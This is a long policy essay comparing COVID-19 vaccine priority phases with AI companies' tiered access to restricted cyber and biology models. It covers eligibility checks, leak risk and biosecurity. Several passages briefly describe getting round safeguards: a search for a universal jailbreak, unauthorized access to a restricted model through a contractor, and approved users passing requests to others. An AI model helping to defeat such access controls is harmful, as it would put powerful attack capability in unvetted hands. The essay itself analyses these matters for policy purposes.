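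The survey has some weaknesses. Four in five people in the simpler group lived in Georgia, and about three in four in the complex group lived in California, so this is largely a comparison of two states. The survey also left out anyone who already had a vaccine, many of whom must have understood the rules well enough. On the other hand, it excluded people whose jobs did not clearly match a category, who were probably the most confused.

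Conversely, about one in five ineligible people thought they were eligible, and this mistake was no more common under complex rules. Such mistakes matter wherever officials take people at their word. New York's booking website relied on applicants to confirm that they met the criteria for age, health or employment, according to *Assessing New York City's COVID-19 Vaccine Rollout Strategy*. Under such a system, some people jump the queue by lying and others by honest mistake. Officials cannot tell from the form who lied and who was mistaken, so queue-jumpers are hard to count.

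Requiring proof of eligibility keeps out more people who do not qualify, but it also stops some who do. Florida required people under 50 with a health condition to get written permission from a doctor, which was a real obstacle for those without a regular doctor. AI companies face a similar tradeoff when they check who their users are.

Some categories were also hard to define or defend. North Carolina gave access to any adult who had smoked more than 100 cigarettes in their lifetime. New York admitted adults with conditions such as obesity on February 15, more than three weeks before healthy people in their early sixties. In Britain, Hallett found that it was "far from straightforward" to place pregnant women, unpaid carers and people with learning disabilities. The four UK nations defined unpaid carers differently, according to Bhatt Murphy's *DPO Press Release Module 4 Covid Inquiry* (2026),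 a law firm's statement for disabled people's organisations. The statement also cites a report to the inquiry that all the vaccination centres with disabled access "were fully booked for months", which made priority less useful to people who needed that access.

It is less certain whether simple rules also led to more vaccinations. In *A descriptive investigation of the impact of statewide distribution policies*, Iacocca, Vallen and colleagues (2025) used daily figures from 2,876 American counties for the first half of 2021. They separately examined the share of a county's people who qualified by age and the number of targeted groups that also qualified, out of seven such as teachers and grocery workers. After adjusting for differences such as population density and barriers to health care, they estimated that a county where everyone qualified by age would have a vaccination rate 7.8 percentage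 points higher than one where nobody did. Each additional targeted group was associated with a rate half a percentage point lower.

This result and the Associated Press finding that wide eligibility went with slow progress could both be right, despite their apparent conflict, if age bands are easy to run but long lists of occupations are not. The Associated Press analysis combined every route to eligibility on a single date, while Iacocca and colleagues separated age from the other routes and followed counties for six months.

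The county study is not strong enough to settle the matter, and its authors say it does not show causes. The two measures of eligibility rose almost in step (correlation 0.88), which makes their effects hard to separate, although the authors argue that comparing counties on the same day solves this problem. Some of the data also look incomplete, since they put Colorado's vaccination rate at 6.3% on June 1, when the average was 42.6%.

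Age rules also have a drawback, because people of the same age can face very different risks. *Geographically-targeted COVID-19 vaccination is more equitable and averts more deaths* accepts that age rules are easy to administer but argues for also prioritising the neighbourhoods with the highest death rates. Residents would not need a doctor's letter, but few people know which census tract they live in, so they would have to look up their address or wait for the health department to contact them. Putting a clinic in a poor neighbourhood does little by itself to ensure that its residents get the doses.

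There is little direct evidence on whether one order saved more lives than another. The state and county comparisons measured doses rather than deaths. Hallett cites an estimate that vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England by March 2023, but that estimate compares the programme with no vaccine. The case for putting older people first still rests mainly on death rates and on simulations like those of Bubar and colleagues.

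### How the phases ended

The American phases ended within about four months. In March 2021 President Biden challenged the governors to make every adult eligible by May 1. Most places opened to everyone aged 16 and over between late March and the end of April, according to *COVID-19 Vaccine Rollouts and the Reproduction of Urban Spatial Inequality*, and all American adults were eligible before the deadline. New York went through ten stages between December 14 and April 6, and the last five took less than four weeks, so being placed in one of those late groups rather than the next changed a person's wait by only about a week.

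Vaccine was still scarce nationally when the states opened, so they did not wait for a surplus. The totals in the same study show how quickly one arrived:

| Period in 2021 | People getting a first dose |
|---|---|
| January | 25 million |
| February | 27 million |
| March | 54 million |
| April | 43 million |
| May to August | 13 million a month, on average |

First doses doubled in March, while most of the restrictions still applied, so growing supply must explain much of that rise. In April far more people were eligible, yet fewer got a first dose than in March. Second doses took up some of the April supply, but by May growth had levelled off, and the main problem had shifted from deciding who should go first to persuading the people who had not come.

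Britain kept its age bands for longer. The government planned to offer a first dose to everyone over 50 or at risk by April 15 and to every adult by July 31, according to a document on the website of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). By July, almost 87% of adults in England had received at least one dose, as had about 90% in Scotland and Wales and nearly 82% in Northern Ireland. The simple rules may have helped, but Britain also had a national health service to deliver the vaccine, and Hallett credits the people who planned and ran the programme.

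### Lessons for other priority lists

Anyone drawing up a priority list should ask beforehand whether the people at the top want what it offers. In a survey of care-home workers in November 2020, the month before the first clinic opened, fewer than half said they would accept a vaccine at once. An organiser who had asked the same question then could have started by answering workers' questions about side effects. Organisers should afterwards track how many people are protected, because counting those eligible would have made the care-home programme look complete on its first day.

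The Stanford case suggests that before using a ranking, its designers should run it with the exact quantity available in the first round and show the result to the groups it affects. This takes little effort, and the residents would have spotted the problem in minutes. People should also have a quick way to appeal, because some of those a formula wrongly leaves out will not be able to organise a protest.

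The timing of each new phase should depend on the capacity to serve the people in it. West Virginia built its clinics before it opened eligibility widely and did well, while South Carolina invited people and then had to cancel their appointments. Unfilled appointments are a useful sign that the next phase should open, and Mississippi's suggest that a phase can last too long for people who are not yet eligible.

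The evidence on detailed categories is weaker, but it favours using few of them, preferably ones that officials can check from records they already hold. When a finer distinction is worth making, it works better for organisers to go to the people concerned, as pharmacies did in care homes, than for everyone to study the rules. Finer distinctions are also less valuable when they last only a short time. If the next group becomes eligible just a week later, almost any reasonable order will do, and the effort is better spent on delivery.

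## Which users now get restricted AI models first?

By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both ran programmes that gave approved users a stronger model, or the same model with fewer safeguards, for work in cybersecurity and biology. The first users worked mostly at large technology companies and other organisations whose software many others depend on. Anthropic's second group waited eight weeks, and most independent security researchers waited six months before they could apply for a Mythos model. By comparison, in the last phases of New York's vaccine rollout, the next group often became eligible within about a week.

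### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to give selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, which the public could not use. Its eleven launch partners were four large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), three makers of chips or network equipment (NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco), two security companies (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. Most of the partners make products that run on other people's computers and networks. Google also builds frontier models that compete with Anthropic's.

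The 40 or so further organisations build or maintain critical software, and Anthropic let them scan open-source code as well as their own. Partners could also use the model for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to see how a real attacker might get in. This gave them access to the model's offensive skills as well as its defensive ones, and Anthropic seems to have relied mainly on its choice of partners to prevent misuse.

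Anthropic paid for much of the early use. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, which is about $2 million for each of the first 50 organisations if they shared it evenly, and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. After that, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

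On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, health care, communications and hardware among the industries the first group had not covered well. Many of the new partners were companies or nonprofits that maintain code used by many other organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access. The telecoms company BT was the first British firm to join publicly, according to Hale's *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (2026).

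The June announcement also came closer to a selection rule than the April one. Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This estimate measures how many people depend on an organisation, not how often criminals attack it or how poor its defences are. A hospital group serving one city would fall far below 100 million even if criminals attacked it every week, though the word "most" leaves room for exceptions.

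Anthropic planned to add more providers of essential infrastructure next, along with safety testers and maintainers of critical open-source software. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 members, which was at most roughly one in a thousand of them.

### A public model and a restricted one

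In the same June announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards good enough to release Mythos-level capabilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer who had. Within about a week it released Fable 5 to the public, which it managed by making the safeguards broader but less precise. They covered most requests about biology and chemistry, and in Anthropic's own tests they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks.

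In those tests, nobody tried to get round the safeguards. Separately, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on many kinds of request, and did not find one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made some progress towards one in a brief first attempt. The split between the two models depends on the safeguards, because a reliable jailbreak would give any Fable user much of what Anthropic reserves for Mythos users.

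Broad safeguards also created a new group of people who had to wait for access. A professional penetration tester could use Fable to write reports or fix code, but not for the penetration testing itself. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's public models "block most cyber work", though the company was still trying to reduce the number of harmless coding requests they blocked.

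Anthropic has kept the split in later versions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two models released on November 9 are again the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Both cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. This is less than Mythos Preview cost, so price is less of a barrier for organisations with permission. A hypothetical scan that reads 100 million tokens and writes 10 million would now cost $1,200, down from $3,750.

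In August Anthropic also began offering some of Mythos's results without the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that most of the danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Customers on its Enterprise plan could therefore have Mythos 5 scan code they owned and receive a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix, but they could not ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic was also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way.

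The lead developer of curl had a similar arrangement, receiving scan results in the spring instead of direct access. A small team with no time to learn a new tool may find a finished list of flaws more useful than direct access. In October Anthropic (2026) extended this kind of help with free, regular scans for open-source projects that sign up. It also launched a programme that sends engineers and models to organisations that protect the control systems of power grids, water supplies and transport networks.

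### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 6 Anthropic replaced its invitation-based approach with one that resembles applying for a licence. Its Cyber Verification Program had previously given vetted security teams fewer safeguards on weaker models, at a single level of access. The new version has three access tiers, all of which include Mythos. The rules for each are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page:

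| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming and ranking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No set limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits (working attacks on a flaw) | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
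| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight software | Organisations | 25 | None |

The two lower tiers, Defense Access and Red Team Access, are very different in practice. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives results for one model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 50 cyber tasks. Without approval, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they still blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. On this test, Defense Access was much closer to having no approval than to Red Team Access. The figures do not measure how often the safeguards interrupt ordinary defensive work, which most people with Defense Access would want to know.

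An individual applying for Defense Access, such as a volunteer who maintains an open-source program, needs a paid plan and a passport or similar photo ID, has to describe the security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation also has to supply its legal name, address and registration number.

Red Team Access requires more evidence, and meeting the requirements does not guarantee approval. A penetration testing firm can meet them with one recognised credential, such as full membership of an international forum of incident response teams or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent client reference, contract or test report. An organisation's own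 testing team must show that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

Anthropic checks some conditions more strictly than others. It prefers evidence it can confirm independently, such as a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. But it asks organisations to attest to their own security measures, such as background checks and company-controlled devices. New York's vaccine booking website also relied on people's word. Anthropic can enforce other conditions through its own software. If an organisation using its developer console exceeds the user limit for one of the two higher tiers, all the organisation's workspaces lose their special access until the number of users is back within the limit.

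The rules are also getting stricter for people who already have access. From December 15, users with Defense Access need phishing-resistant sign-in and can no longer use long-lived API keys, the passwords that let a program send requests to the model. With some exemptions, Anthropic records what users do in all three tiers. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It bans extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data in every tier.

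Anthropic announced that early Glasswing members would move to Specialized Access, the least restricted tier. A new applicant for that tier has to show which necessary tasks Red Team Access would not allow, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. Anthropic mentioned no such test for existing members, so some of them may now have more access than they would get if they applied as new members.

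### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI argued for a wider first group in the same month that Anthropic launched Glasswing. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) criticises limiting cyber models to "a very small number of approved partners", without naming Glasswing. It argues that criminals already get useful help from weaker models and will not wait for defenders to catch up. It proposes several levels of access instead, with stricter checks for more powerful or less restricted models.

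Its priorities still overlapped with Anthropic's. It wanted to start with companies whose work protects thousands or millions of other people, and put the financial sector first among industries. It also promised access for defenders at every level of government. Because many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities could not run the models themselves, it planned to reach them through security companies and other intermediaries.

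OpenAI called the programme Trusted Access for Cyber and now runs it as part of Daybreak, its set of security products. OpenAI gives the rules for individuals, who go through these steps:

1. They take out an eligible paid plan and turn on Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways of signing in.
2. They register at least one physical security key, a small device holding a sign-in credential that nobody can copy off it. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count.
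3. They prove who they are. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a check of government ID through the company Persona, along with "know your customer" checks like those at a bank and signals such as the condition of the person's device.
4. OpenAI reviews the application. OpenAI lists identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely among the factors it considers.
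5. Approved users switch Daybreak on when they need it. In the main app it is off by default, and until they turn it on they get the same refusals as everyone else.

The identity check connects an account to a real person, and the physical key makes it harder for someone else to steal that account. Neither stops an approved person from running requests for a friend, which is one of the leaks Solaiman warned about.

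Organisations apply through an administrator and describe their security work, their abilities and the workspace they plan to use. The form also asks whether they are a government body or work for one. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says these questions are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and are meant to work alongside the usual safeguards. Signing a commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

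Daybreak has two tiers. Blue is for everyday defence, such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and responding to attacks. Red is for advanced, authorised security assessments and research into flaws. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models. On the newer GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards for Blue users and reduces refusals only for Red. The same rule applies to GPT-6 Astra, except for Blue users inside an organisation that also has Red approval. Red organisations can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model, but they need separate approval for its successor, GPT-6 Cyber.

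OpenAI's tiers work partly as phases. Approved organisations get the newest models with fewer refusals, while individuals get fewer refusals only on older models. OpenAI was working to reduce refusals on Astra for Blue users, which would be the next phase. In October, Anthropic instead included its newest Mythos model in its lowest tier, which still blocks many kinds of work.

People can lose individual access to Daybreak by turning off Advanced Account Security, removing their last qualifying key or moving to a plan that does not qualify. Existing users had until October 1 to meet the key requirement. Anyone who loses access because of their security settings must fix them, prove their identity again and reapply, and approval is not guaranteed. Losing Daybreak does not affect their ordinary ChatGPT account.

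Mistakes can also end access. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed some individuals from Blue, then apologised and invited them to reapply. It reviewed them under its current rules and did not promise to restore their access. Its support staff cannot overrule a failed identity check or explain why it failed. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions.

Anthropic could rely on the reputation of the organisations it invited to Glasswing. OpenAI also lets in individuals it doesn't know, so it relies instead on an ID check, a physical key and limits on Blue. Individual access matters because open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in return for rewards, may have no employer to apply for them. Anthropic now accepts such people for Defense Access too, so the companies differ less than they did in April.

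### Biology

Both companies tie access for biology more closely to institutions. GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's model for life-science research. Applicants for OpenAI's trusted access in the life sciences need a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organisation, the authority to apply on its behalf and a research purpose that fits its mission. A vaccine laboratory could presumably meet these requirements for work on viral proteins more easily than a software company. A biologist with no institution could not meet them, although an independent security researcher can apply for Daybreak Blue.

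OpenAI added a way for people developing defences against biological threats to get access. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* invites applications from universities, nonprofits, government-affiliated groups, mission-driven companies and other qualified research teams worldwide. OpenAI sponsors accepted teams' use of GPT-Rosalind and helps them launch what they build. Suitable projects include spotting outbreaks early, modelling how a disease spreads, and public health measures that do not depend on drugs. Applicants need to show a clear public benefit.

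At the same time OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to selected US government and allied bodies with approved missions in public health or biodefence. It also named three early users:

- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, combines AI with simulation and laboratory tests to design possible medicines and vaccines against new threats.
- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to screen altered enzymes.
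- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) wants to speed up vaccine development, including for an Ebola outbreak that was under way at the time.

All three are large institutions that already did this kind of work, so they are easier to vet. They also have the laboratories to test the model's output.

Anthropic moved more slowly in biology than in cybersecurity. In August, four months after Glasswing began, Fable still blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. Anthropic was working with the US government to set up a life-sciences programme for Mythos-class models, and had only just enrolled the first participants. The programme was still invitation-only in September, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), but by November organisations could apply. Approval for one field does not carry over to the other, so the full biology safeguards still apply to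 a security company with Specialized Access.

### Published and unpublished criteria

The main programmes compare as follows. The last column shows whom each company said it would serve next or, for the Cyber Verification Program, a use that it had not yet opened:

| Programme | First users | Stated reason | Checks | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | About 50 technology companies and maintainers of critical software | Fix widely used software before attackers have similar models | Anthropic's choice; security requirements | Essential infrastructure, open-source maintainers, safety testers |
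| Cyber Verification Program | Vetted security teams, on weaker models | Give more defenders capabilities that public models block | Identity, security measures, and proof of expertise for higher tiers | Customers of products that let them prompt the model |
| Daybreak | Vetted security professionals and organisations | Equip defenders faster than attackers can adapt | Identity, intended use, and a physical key for individuals | Fewer refusals on Astra for Blue users |
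| Rosalind Biodefense | Biodefence developers and research institutions | Give an advantage to those who prevent and respond to biological threats | Qualified team, defensive project, public benefit | More developers and government partners |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | A small number of biomedical researchers | Speed up research and new therapies | Approval by Anthropic | More life-science organisations |

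Red Team Access has the most detailed public criteria, and a firm can see which documents it needs before it applies. OpenAI is similarly exact about the keys and settings an individual needs for Daybreak Blue. Both companies are much vaguer about how they judge applicants who meet the basic conditions. OpenAI, for example, names the factors it considers but not their weights, so applicants cannot tell how much a strong public benefit would offset a higher risk.

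Glasswing's criteria are the least clear. The June announcement gives the figure of 100 million people but does not explain the method behind it. It also does not name the new partners or list the security requirements they had to meet, so outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic passed over an equally qualified organisation.

There are good reasons to keep some of this private. A criminal who knew exactly which signals a check uses could fake them, and thieves could use a public list of organisations with a powerful hacking tool to find out where to steal it. These reasons apply less to the order in which a company reviews qualified applicants. Most current rules set a standard for applicants but do not rank those who meet it. That makes little difference when a decision takes two days, but high demand has delayed reviews for Red Team Access, and some applicants now wait while others go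 ahead.

Anthropic's help page gives no order of priority for that queue, but it does tell applicants that reviews go faster when staff can independently confirm their evidence. This may favour firms with certificates and public records over equally skilled ones without them, much as gaps in Stanford's records counted against its residents. The residents could at least see who was on the list and work out what had gone wrong.

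## Which parts of the vaccine reasoning hold for AI access?

The vaccine reasoning is a good guide to which organisations AI access should protect first, but a poor guide to which of them should have direct access, because a powerful hacking tool gives its user the power to harm others. A vaccine dose protects its recipient without giving them that power, so vaccine committees could often treat the two questions as one decision.

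AI policy researchers Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) come close to making this comparison in *Beyond Glasswing*. They liken restricted access to a quarantine, which gives people time to develop and distribute a vaccine, and AI-based security tools to the vaccine itself. They want to help the most vulnerable early, as in the pandemic. They do not test how far the analogy holds, so the arguments for or against each part of it rest largely on inference.

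### What is scarce

Vaccine committees had to ration doses because demand far exceeded both the supply and the capacity to give them, as *Protect or prevent* describes. Giving a dose to a nurse therefore meant that someone else went without.

Access to frontier models can be scarce for a similar reason. Leicht, in *Cut Off*, points out that each extra user needs a lot of computing power, whereas a software company can sell another licence at almost no cost. He described Anthropic as so short of capacity in spring 2026 that it was seeking deals for other firms' data centres, including those of its rival xAI. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reports that some sceptics suspected this shortage was the real reason for restricting Mythos Preview, though Anthropic said its motive was purely safety.

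Later events mostly support Anthropic. When it released Fable 5 in June, an Anthropic executive told Fortune (2026) that the company had become more confident in its safeguards. Her statement alone would prove little, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so requests to either should take about the same computing power. A shortage of computing power therefore cannot explain why Anthropic sold Fable to anyone while still restricting Mythos. It might explain part of the restriction in April, when the public had no version of the model.

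If a company restricts a model by choice, giving one organisation access does not take it away from another. A vaccine committee could make a healthy 40-year-old wait because a 75-year-old needed the dose more, but an AI company that refuses a security firm needs to show that giving the firm access would add too much danger. If two groups are equally safe and would both benefit, there is no good reason to make either wait.

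Vaccine-style ranking fits better where resources are limited, such as money or staff time to review applications. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, and aimed for defenders to use the subsidised access within six months. Helping one water utility therefore leaves less for another. OpenAI gave priority to essential services and other organisations with small security budgets, much like giving scarce doses to those who need them most.

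### Two meanings of "risk group"

A risk group in vaccination is a set of people in danger, but in AI access the term could also cover people who might endanger others, either deliberately or by losing control of their accounts. An order of access has to account for both kinds of risk, and the organisations most in danger may also be the least safe recipients.

American water utilities, for example, would be near the front if need alone decided the order of access. Corman (2026), in *Research-Driven Resilience*, told a congressional subcommittee that only about 420 of the country's roughly 53,000 community water systems belong to the sector's body for sharing threat information. Much of their equipment is old and hard to update, and many of their staff have had little cybersecurity training. Chinese army hackers have already broken into some facilities.

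The poor security that leaves a utility vulnerable also makes it a risky holder of a tool that can write attacks, because its login is probably more likely to be stolen than Microsoft's. Vaccines don't raise this problem, since a frail patient is no more likely than a healthy one to misuse a vaccine.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online chat gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information from an earlier breach at another company to guess where the model was located. They had reportedly not used it for attacks. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and said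 that each new member of the approved group made one more likely.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations given access. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking its access (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak among *n* organisations would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 39% for 50 organisations and 87% for 200, roughly the sizes of Project Glasswing in April and June. Everyone bears that risk, including people who gain nothing from the programme. Choosing partners carefully addresses only part of it, since the reported leak came through Anthropic's own contractor.

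*Queue questions* offers a way to handle the conflict by separating whom to protect first from whom to vaccinate first. For example, there is a strong case for protecting old people from flu by vaccinating children, because the vaccine works better in children and reduces transmission. Likewise, a water utility could be among the first protected without having access to the AI itself, if a better-protected organisation used it to scan the utility's systems and helped with the repairs.

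Some products already on sale work this way. Anthropic's scanning service for enterprise customers requires a person to review the results, according to *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026). OpenAI announced more than 35 products and services through which its partners use its cyber models for customers.

### Shared software or fragile services first?

A fix in widely used software protects far more people than the team that makes it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the best-known case. It reports 271 flaws, 180 of which were serious and could be triggered by an attacker through normal use, such as a visit to a web page. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws from all sources in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. A patch is better than a vaccine in this respect, because a vaccinated person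 protects a limited number of contacts, while Mozilla can send the same fix to every Firefox user at little extra cost.

The number of fixes doesn't show how many attacks were prevented, because Mozilla does not usually test whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in practice, and in most cases one serious flaw is not enough to take over the browser. More than 100 people also contributed code to the work. An organisation with the same model but only two programmers would have found many of the flaws and struggled to fix them.

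A water utility that scans its own network is more like the frail patient, because most of the benefit stays with the utility and its customers. But those customers can include hospitals, which cannot run for long without water. This is partly why Corman's project concentrates on water. The project looks for services whose loss could contribute to deaths within 24 to 48 hours. The National Academies would have called this a risk of harm to society.

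Ee and Kraprayoon describe a choice between reach, which favours cloud companies and security firms that already serve many customers, and consequences, which favour water, power and parts of the defence industry, especially where repairs are slow. They would include both groups, but a company with limited time or money still has to decide how much to give each.

The same division appears in vaccination. In a worked example from *Potential global impacts of alternative dosing regimen and rollout options*, people aged 25 to 40 account for 36% of infections and 1% of deaths, while people over 65 account for 10% of infections and 90% of deaths. *The impacts of SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dose separation and targeting* found that England's policy of vaccinating older and vulnerable people first was close to the best option because infection was already widespread. It also found that vaccinating the main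 transmitters first could work when cases were low.

If the same reasoning holds for software, defenders should fix shared code first, while few attackers have the capability, and put more effort into fragile services once attacks are under way. The programmes roughly followed this order. Glasswing started with widely used software in April, and OpenAI put more money into frontline services in September, after attacks on American water systems. Neither company gave this reason for its timing.

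Some organisations are important on both counts. A maker of industrial control equipment could fix a flaw in a pump controller that many water utilities use, which makes it perhaps the closest equivalent to a nurse. But Corman pointed out that Glasswing's first group included no such company. Industry representatives had complained about this, and some firms were still in the process of getting access in May, according to Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026).

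### Time and withdrawal

A company can withdraw access to a model on its own servers, whereas nobody can take back a vaccine dose. In June the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Mythos later returned on a limited basis, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Being able to withdraw access makes some mistakes less harmful, because a company can let in an unfamiliar security firm for a trial period, limit what the firm does and remove it if something looks wrong.

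After access is withdrawn, a user still has any flaws they found and any working attacks they saved. Honest users also lose some of their protection, whereas vaccinated people keep theirs. A hospital that relies on a model to check new software keeps the repairs it has already made, but it can no longer run those checks.

The harm from waiting also changes over time. Someone vaccinated in April instead of January was at risk for three more months, but then got much the same protection. A defender who gets a model after attackers have an equivalent one has no head start. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models are about eight months behind the frontier, so a first phase of eight months could leave later groups without a head start.

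A head start is also useless if nobody prepares during it. Ee and Kraprayoon give the example of China, which kept COVID-19 out for about two years but had a wave of deaths when it ended its restrictions, partly because too few old people had accepted the vaccine. For AI access, this supports putting organisations that can fix things quickly ahead of equally important ones that cannot yet act on the results.

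Vaccine phases ended with everyone eligible, but AI phases may not. An organisation that does ordinary software work cannot apply for Mythos 5.2 and has to use a public model, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). For such organisations, access is more like a licence for a dangerous chemical than a place in a queue.

### Commercial advantage

Early vaccination rarely gave one company an advantage over another, partly because priority was based on age and occupation. When an American state made grocery workers eligible, workers at every chain there became eligible at the same time. Glasswing chose individual companies, so one security firm could have Mythos Preview while its competitor did not.

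Organisations valued that advantage enough to spend two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Companies that can call their products "Mythos-vetted" may gain an advantage over rivals, according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times article. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the restrictions excessive and probably bad for long-term security.

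Commercial unfairness is a weak reason to delay everyone. If Anthropic had made Mozilla wait until every other browser maker was ready, Firefox users would have stayed exposed for longer and nobody else would have been safer. Unfairness is a stronger reason to open access to a whole category at once, such as every browser maker that meets the security requirements. An AI company could also let early users scan their own code but not build products with the model until their competitors can do the same.

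### Cybersecurity and biology

A head start works best where defenders can finish a repair quickly and copy it everywhere, which is rarely possible in biology. A team that designs a promising vaccine with an AI model still has to test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. CEPI, the epidemic-preparedness coalition, supports the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even if the mission succeeds, early doses will be scarce, and someone will have to decide who gets them first.

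Leicht expects defenders to need perhaps a few more weeks for biological risks than for cyber ones. That seems too short if they have to develop a new medicine or vaccine. A few extra weeks is more plausible for measures that work against many threats at once, such as screening orders for dangerous biological material, which is about the closest biological equivalent to a software patch.

In biology, therefore, there is less reason to give a first group early access and more reason to keep the most dangerous functions restricted for a long time. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic reduced the biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology. After that, most biologists had less need for special access, and the remaining restrictions affected fewer people.

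CEPI plans to control access to its own AI platform for vaccine development in a similar way. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, describe tiers based on how much harm each tool or dataset could do, with stricter checks for the more dangerous ones. They want clear criteria set in advance, so that responsible users anywhere in the world can get what they need, especially during an outbreak. Participants at a workshop in Nairobi added that judgements about who is a trusted user should depend on local context. An outbreak may begin near a small laboratory that few outsiders have heard of, which would be harder to verify than a well-known university.

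The two fields differ less when patches are slow to reach users. Corman warned that many organisations will not install a patch quickly even when one exists, and that equipment makers often do not know which open-source code their products contain. A water plant with a 20-year-old controller may therefore wait about as long for protection as people do for a new vaccine.

### Two rival models

Vaccine phases are not the only precedent for giving some people access before others:

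| Model | What early recipients get | What decides who is first | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine phases | A dose | Risk, and the value of a person's work | Enough supply |
| Embargoed disclosure | Details of a flaw | Ability to fix it | A fix, or a leak |
| Emergency authorisation | A product without full approval | A separate decision | Full approval, withdrawal, or the end of the emergency |
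| Restricted AI access | A tool that can find many flaws | Trust, and the value of the work | Better safeguards, or rivals catching up |

The security industry usually handles a newly found flaw through **embargoed disclosure**, in which the finder tells the maker privately and both keep the flaw secret until a fix is ready. In June 2017 researchers reported Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in computer processors that could let an attacker read passwords and other private data from memory. Google's security team normally gave companies 90 days to fix a flaw, but these were so complex that the team planned to wait until January 9, 2018 to announce them, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*.

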